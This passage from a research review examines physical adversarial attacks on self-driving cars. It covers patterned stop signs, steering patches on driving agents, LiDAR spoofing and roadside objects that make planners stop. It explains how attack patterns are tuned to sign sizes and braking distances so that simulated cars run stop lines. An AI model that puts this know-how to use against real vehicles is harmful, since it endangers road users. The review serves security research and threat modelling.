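The same study's results can be used to check how well transfer between research models predicts success on commercial cars. The table lists the three attacks by their usual abbreviations. The two middle columns show results from Wang and colleagues' own transfer tests on six research models, first averaged over camera frames and then adjusted for a car that keeps detected signs in memory.

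| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Transfer to six research models | Same tests, adjusted for memory | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 2 of 30 |

The attack with the best published transfer rate failed on every commercial car, and the one with the worst had a success. Two successes are too few to reverse the ranking, but there is no sign that the published rates predict which attack will work on a real car. Even in the laboratory, the rates changed a lot when a different team tested the attacks on different research models.

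Many research models come from a few families of detectors, and developers often train them on the same public datasets, so they are likely to share weaknesses. A pattern that transfers between two of them may exploit a weakness that a manufacturer's model doesn't have. A production car may also differ in its camera, image processing, training data and the confidence it requires before it reports a sign, and the pattern has to work despite all these differences at once.

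Sun and colleagues report that JackZebra's patches had high success rates against two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP, and take this as evidence that the patches transfer well. Both are research agents, so the results provide little evidence about whether the patches would work on a robotaxi whose model has a different design and training data.

Attacks can transfer to commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, designed without access to the target model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Two newer studies also attacked closed products without their weights, but neither relied on a pattern optimised on one neural network working on another. In 2025 Burbano and colleagues misled GPT-4o with written signs, and they could query the model. In 2026 Bhupathiraju and colleagues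 misled commercial stereo cameras with repeating patterns, which exploited a weakness in how stereo cameras measure distance.

### Why old failures don't settle the question

The 28 failures show only that three particular attacks didn't work on these cars, which might still be vulnerable to a pattern designed for them. The attacks date from 2018 to 2022 and targeted research models. Wang and colleagues had to recreate them because none of the original teams had released its code. Their versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the original test models, so poor copying probably isn't the main reason for the failures.

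More importantly, the attacks used no feedback from the cars. Nobody adjusted a pattern after it failed on C3, for example, or optimised one to keep the sign hidden for the whole approach. Jing and colleagues adapted their markings to the Tesla's actual network and got the car to follow them. That was a different task on older software, so the two studies can't be compared directly, but the contrast suggests that access to feedback could matter a great deal.

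An attacker who knew about the memory might also choose a different goal. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with memory taken into account, transferred patterns designed to create a fake sign succeeded 64.2% of the time, while patterns from the same earlier work designed to hide a sign succeeded only 12.4%. They didn't test fake signs on the commercial cars. A fake stop sign wouldn't make a car run a real one, but it might make a car brake where other drivers don't expect it.

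### The experiment that would settle it

Existing studies differ in the attacker's knowledge, the car, the task and the year. A better experiment would give several teams the same goal on the same production cars and change only what each team knows. Each level of knowledge below includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | What the team receives | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
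| Public | Make, specifications and open-source surrogate models | Wang and colleagues, on four commercial cars |
| Owner | A car of the same model, with its normal display and behaviour | The choice between six patterns on C2, in hindsight |
| Outputs | The model's output for any image | Jing and colleagues, on a Tesla with 2018 software |
| Full | The weights, architecture and planning rules | Chen and colleagues, on OpenPilot's model and recorded video |

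All the teams would need the same surface to put a pattern on, the same preparation time and enough passes at road speed to measure a success rate. They would also have to design new attacks for these cars, because running an old pattern at each level would only repeat the earlier failures. Success should be judged by what the car does, for example whether it stops at the line.

If owners did nearly as well as teams with the weights, keeping the weights secret would give little protection, and the argument about white-box access would matter much less. If only the teams with the weights succeeded, the weights would be worth defending, and white-box results would be weak evidence about the threat from strangers. If every team failed, that would be the best evidence so far that a car resists this kind of attack, though a better search could still find an attack that works.

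A manufacturer could run this experiment now, since it has the weights and the cars. Outside researchers could run a version with OpenPilot on a closed track by withholding the published model from some teams. The results would apply directly only to OpenPilot, but the experiment would at least compare attackers with different levels of knowledge on the same moving car.

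## Does fooling the model change how the car drives?

The tests on four commercial cars measured sign recognition but not braking, and most research on these attacks has a similar limitation. In a 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that researchers had measured the effect on driving for only 16 of 63 attacks and defences (25.4%). For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. Likely reasons are that a self-driving test vehicle can cost $250,000 and that a simulator takes a lot of adapting.

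Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found only 21 suitable papers for their taxonomy of system-level attacks. To qualify, an attack had to manipulate a vehicle's surroundings and make the vehicle itself violate its functional or safety requirements, not just cause a wrong prediction by the model. Their database search returned 9,748 papers, and filtering by publication venue left 1,125. They then followed up references and had three reviewers assess the candidates. Many of the 1,125 were probably about something else, so these figures can't be used to work out what share of attack papers measure driving.

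The missing measurements matter because a threat model limited to one component may include attacks that don't change how the car drives and leave out attacks that stop the car without fooling any model.

### Two gaps

An attack has to cross two gaps, which Shen and colleagues call "system-to-AI" (from a physical change to the model's input) and "AI-to-system" (from the model's error to the car's behaviour).

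Wong and colleagues encountered the system-to-AI gap even in a simulator. They designed a road patch to make TCP, one of their three driving agents, stop the car. The simulator's daylight bleached the patch's colours, and a version designed without allowing for light and colour had no effect. A version that did allow for them stopped the car in all three trials, but the researchers had also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which nobody can do on a real road.

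For a stop sign, the AI-to-system gap depends mostly on the car's braking distance and its tracker.

### A sign missed at long range

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and its camera records 20 frames per second. The distance it needs to stop is:

d = v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², d is about 15 metres.

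A pattern on a stop sign hides it from the detector until the car is 20 metres from the stop line. After that, the detector finds the sign in every frame. The tracker needs four detections before it accepts the sign, and the car covers 2.7 metres in that time. The tracker therefore accepts the sign 17.3 metres from the line, and the car can still stop. Yet if the researchers count frames from 45 metres away, the pattern fools the detector in 56% of them.

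The same errors could be dangerous in a car that brakes more gently. At 3.4 m/s², stopping takes 26.4 metres, so the car would overshoot the line unless its planner allowed harder braking in an emergency.

Hiding the sign only at close range has a different problem, because the tracker may already have it. If the tracker deletes a sign after T seconds without a detection, the pattern has to keep it hidden over a distance of about:

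H = vT + v² / (2a)

With T = 2 seconds and gentle braking, H is 12 metres at 10 mph, 20 metres at 15 mph and 53 metres at 30 mph. This assumes that the detector could otherwise detect the sign at that distance.

The pattern also has to work in every frame. Two seconds is 40 frames, and if a pattern has an independent 98% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, its chance of hiding it in all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that even a 98% success rate against a detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

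### Stop signs in 45 driving conditions

Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks on a simulated car with a detector, tracker, planner and controller. They describe 45 conditions, which combine five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day and three kinds of weather. The tracker accepted a sign after four detections and deleted it after 40 consecutive misses, and the planner braked at 3.4 m/s², as in the gentle case above.

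Two of the attacks, RP₂ and SIB, never made the car cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, succeeded only at 10 mph. At 25 mph, in clear weather at noon, it hid the sign in every frame within 10 metres and in 88% of frames within 20 metres. The car still stopped every time because the tracker had registered the sign earlier and kept it in memory.

Even at 10 mph, ShapeShifter worked on only two of the three versions of the driving system. It failed on the third, apparently the one that also took sign positions from a detailed map.

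The range of conditions was narrower than the number 45 suggests. In the detailed results, light and weather seem to vary only at 25 mph. For SIB, which the researchers could not fully reproduce, they used the failure rates in the original paper and didn't vary light or weather.

ShapeShifter's effect on the detector in the simulator had an average correlation of 0.75 with its effect in 20 real drives at 10 mph. This is reasonable support for the simulated detections, but it doesn't test whether a real car would have stopped.

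### Designing the pattern around the brakes

A year before the tests on commercial cars, Wang, Luo and colleagues combined real camera footage with a simulated car in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector found them. The simulator then dropped detections at random to match the measured rates.

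One study tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None of the original attacks caused a violation, although their success rates against the detectors averaged about 45%.

The highest of those rates, 71.2% for RP₂ on the YOLOv2 detector, overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 could not detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Calculated the same way, the miss rate for the ordinary sign is about 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

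Wang and colleagues then changed how they designed the patterns, in two ways. Earlier attacks had treated every apparent size of the sign as equally likely. The size in the image is:

s = L × f / D

The sign's apparent size in the image is s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length, L is the sign's real size and D is its distance from the camera. At constant speed, a car records as many frames between 40 and 30 metres from the sign as between 20 and 10 metres, but the sign's apparent size grows by only a third over the first stretch and doubles over the second. Most frames therefore show a small sign, and the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s². The improved attack used this distribution.

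It also concentrated on the distances that affect driving. Hiding the sign is pointless once the car is too close to stop, or while it is too far away to detect the sign. The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line. It excludes speeds at which the car also failed to stop for an ordinary sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both |
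|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10%* |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

*After a further change that made the pattern smoother. Without it, the rate was 0%.

With both changes, 43 of 60 runs ended in a violation, compared with none for the original attacks. The attacker needed some knowledge of the car's physics but not the exact settings of its tracker, because Wang and colleagues designed the attack for a tracker that is slow to drop objects that are no longer detected.

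The claim that published attacks never affect driving depended partly on how hard the simulated car braked. In a separate test at 35 mph, the original FTE attack never succeeded when the car braked at 6 m/s², but it succeeded in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker, when the car braked at 3.4 m/s². The improved version succeeded in at least 90% of runs with every combination of settings.

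The original attacks also did better against pedestrians than against stop signs. Collisions occurred in about 47% of simulated runs with a T-shirt pattern from earlier research, and in about 82% with the improved version. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary T-shirt, so some of those collisions may have been due to weak detectors rather than the pattern.

Wang and colleagues may also have made hiding a sign harder than it is in practice, because their simulator dropped each detection independently. Real misses probably cluster, since the view of a sign barely changes from one frame to the next, and a tracker discards a sign after a long run of misses. On the other hand, some commercial cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, so a two-second gap in detection wouldn't be enough to hide it.

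These studies are now mainly of historical interest. They tested detectors and driving software that are several years old, and the older patterns failed largely because nobody had designed them for a moving car. Shen and colleagues mention the view, from a 2017 paper, that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in object detection for self-driving cars. Two papers in 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on such detectors.

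### Rules that overrule the model

Later work tested agents in which a learned model produces the driving plan. In a 2025 study, Wong and colleagues tested three such agents in one simulated town. Rails outputs driving commands directly, NEAT predicts waypoints, and TCP does both. The attacker in the study knows the image model's weights but not the controller or override rules, and cannot alter GPS or LiDAR readings.

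Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, but patches designed to steer it were much less successful. The steering patches were meant to send the car into the opposing lane on a straight road and to make it continue straight at a right turn. Every steering attack on TCP and NEAT failed at first, even though the patches changed the models' predictions. On the straight road, for example, TCP's waypoints pointed left, but the agent didn't steer left.

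The researchers switched off TCP's override rules, and the same attack then pushed the car out of its lane. Switching off NEAT's rules didn't help the attack, probably because of how NEAT's controller turns waypoints into steering.

Wong and colleagues also replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant left turn. With the rules on, the car still stayed in its lane, so even an attacker with perfect control over that prediction would have failed. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this. They calculate that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

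The stopping attacks may have succeeded because the rules compare the car's direction with its route, and a stationary car isn't going the wrong way. Whether a rule helps can therefore depend on the attacker's goal.

The study covers only two locations, and none of the agents is known to run in a deployed car. The 2026 JackZebra results also seem to conflict with its findings, since JackZebra led TCP to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The two teams may have run TCP with different rules, or JackZebra's repeated small corrections may have kept the waypoints within the rules' limits. Finding out would require running both attacks on the same configuration.

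Wong and colleagues propose that threat models should cover the agent's other modules, including what an attacker could do by knowing its code or settings. An attacker who knew TCP's rules could avoid the places where steering attacks can't work, so for that goal, knowing the rules might be as useful as knowing the weights.

### Tracing an error through the car

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey of sensor attacks uses a "system error propagation graph" to show which errors affect how the car drives. The graph's nodes are physical attacks, errors inside the system and physical consequences such as a collision. Each node has attributes, including how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuous it is and how close it is to the car. Arrows link the nodes, and each arrow can have a condition that must hold before the error spreads.

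In one of their examples, an attacker aims laser pulses at the LiDAR to create a false vehicle. On the short path, the detector reports a vehicle directly ahead and the planner brakes hard. The false vehicle must be very close for this to work, which is difficult to achieve against modern LiDARs. A longer path starts with a false vehicle farther away.

| Stage | Error | What the error needs in order to spread |
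|---|---|---|
| Detection | The LiDAR detector reports a vehicle that isn't there | The false LiDAR data outweighs the camera's when the system combines them |
| Tracking | The false vehicle gets a track | It appears in several frames and seems to move |
| Prediction | The system expects the false vehicle to come into conflict with the car | The track is continuous |
| Planning | The planner tries to avoid a collision | The predicted conflict is close |
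| Driving | The car brakes hard | – |

Tracking protected the simulated cars from hidden stop signs, but here it helps the attacker, much as sign memory makes it easier to add a fake sign. Under the graph's rules, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames isn't continuous enough to affect prediction directly. But the tracker fills in the missing frames for a false vehicle as it would for a real one, which makes the error continuous.

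In the graph, a patch on a traffic sign leads to a missed sign, then a planning error, then a broken traffic rule. One condition for the missed sign to cause a planning error is "no map data", so a car with a map of stop signs may avoid the planning error even if it misses the sign.

The graph shows whether a path exists, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. Two experts built a graph for each attack by hand and then resolved their disagreements, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving, so its graphs don't cover the kind of system that JackZebra attacked.

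### Stopping for objects beside the road

Roadside objects can also stop a car whose perception is working perfectly, as in *Too Afraid to Drive*. The attack exploits flaws in behavioural planning, the software that decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes. The attacker's objects and vehicles have to follow traffic laws and driving norms.

One flaw was in how Baidu's Apollo decides whether its lane is clear. The software adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to objects on either side and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide. The buffer can extend into the lane even if the object is entirely outside it. In a lane 2.8 metres wide, buffers on both sides could leave a gap of only 2 metres, so the car would stop with nothing in its way.

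The researchers found such flaws with PlanFuzz, a testing tool that generates objects only in positions where, by normal driving standards, they shouldn't make the car abandon its plan. It excludes a box directly in front of the car, for example, because stopping for it is correct. PlanFuzz also measures how close the planner came to a wrong decision and uses that to choose the next test. It found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

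PlanFuzz needs white-box access to the planner because it is meant for developers checking their own software. The attacker in the threat model can put a box beside the road without that access. A paper should therefore state the tester's knowledge and the attacker's knowledge as separate assumptions. If it only calls its method "white-box", readers may conclude that carrying out the attack requires an expert, when only finding it does. The same ambiguity could affect surveys that count white-box attacks.

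The flaws were in open-source software, and the demonstrations used simulation and recorded sensor data. *Too Afraid to Drive* also describes a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The paper suggests a planning fault because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but there was no official explanation.

### What to state about the car, the driver and the road

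If a paper claims that an attack changes how the car drives, its threat model should describe what happens between the model's output and the car's motion. For a stop-sign attack, this includes how long the tracker keeps a sign in memory, how hard the car can brake and whether the car has a map of signs. For a steering attack, it includes the controller and any rules that can override the model. The threat model should also state which of these the attacker knows. If researchers test only a detector, they should state the attacker's goal as making the detector miss the sign, not making the car run it.

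The simulated stop-sign tests had no driver who might notice that the car wasn't slowing down. A Level 2 car has a driver, so the threat model needs a time limit like the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues used for their road patch. A robotaxi may instead have a remote operator, who isn't always a reliable safeguard. The stuck Waymo car sent two requests for remote help, which made the situation worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

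Whether an attack works and how much harm it does can both depend on the driving situation. ShapeShifter's success at 10 mph is weak evidence that it would work on roads where cars approach at 30 mph. An unnecessary stop may only delay a passenger on an empty street but could cause a crash on a motorway exit.

A short threat model for Wang and colleagues' improved attack could read: "The attacker knows the detector's weights and the car's approximate stopping distance, but not the tracker's settings. The attacker can change the surface of one stop sign. The attack succeeds if a driverless car with no map of signs crosses the stop line after approaching at 25 to 35 mph." A manufacturer whose cars have such a map would then know that the result may not apply to those cars.
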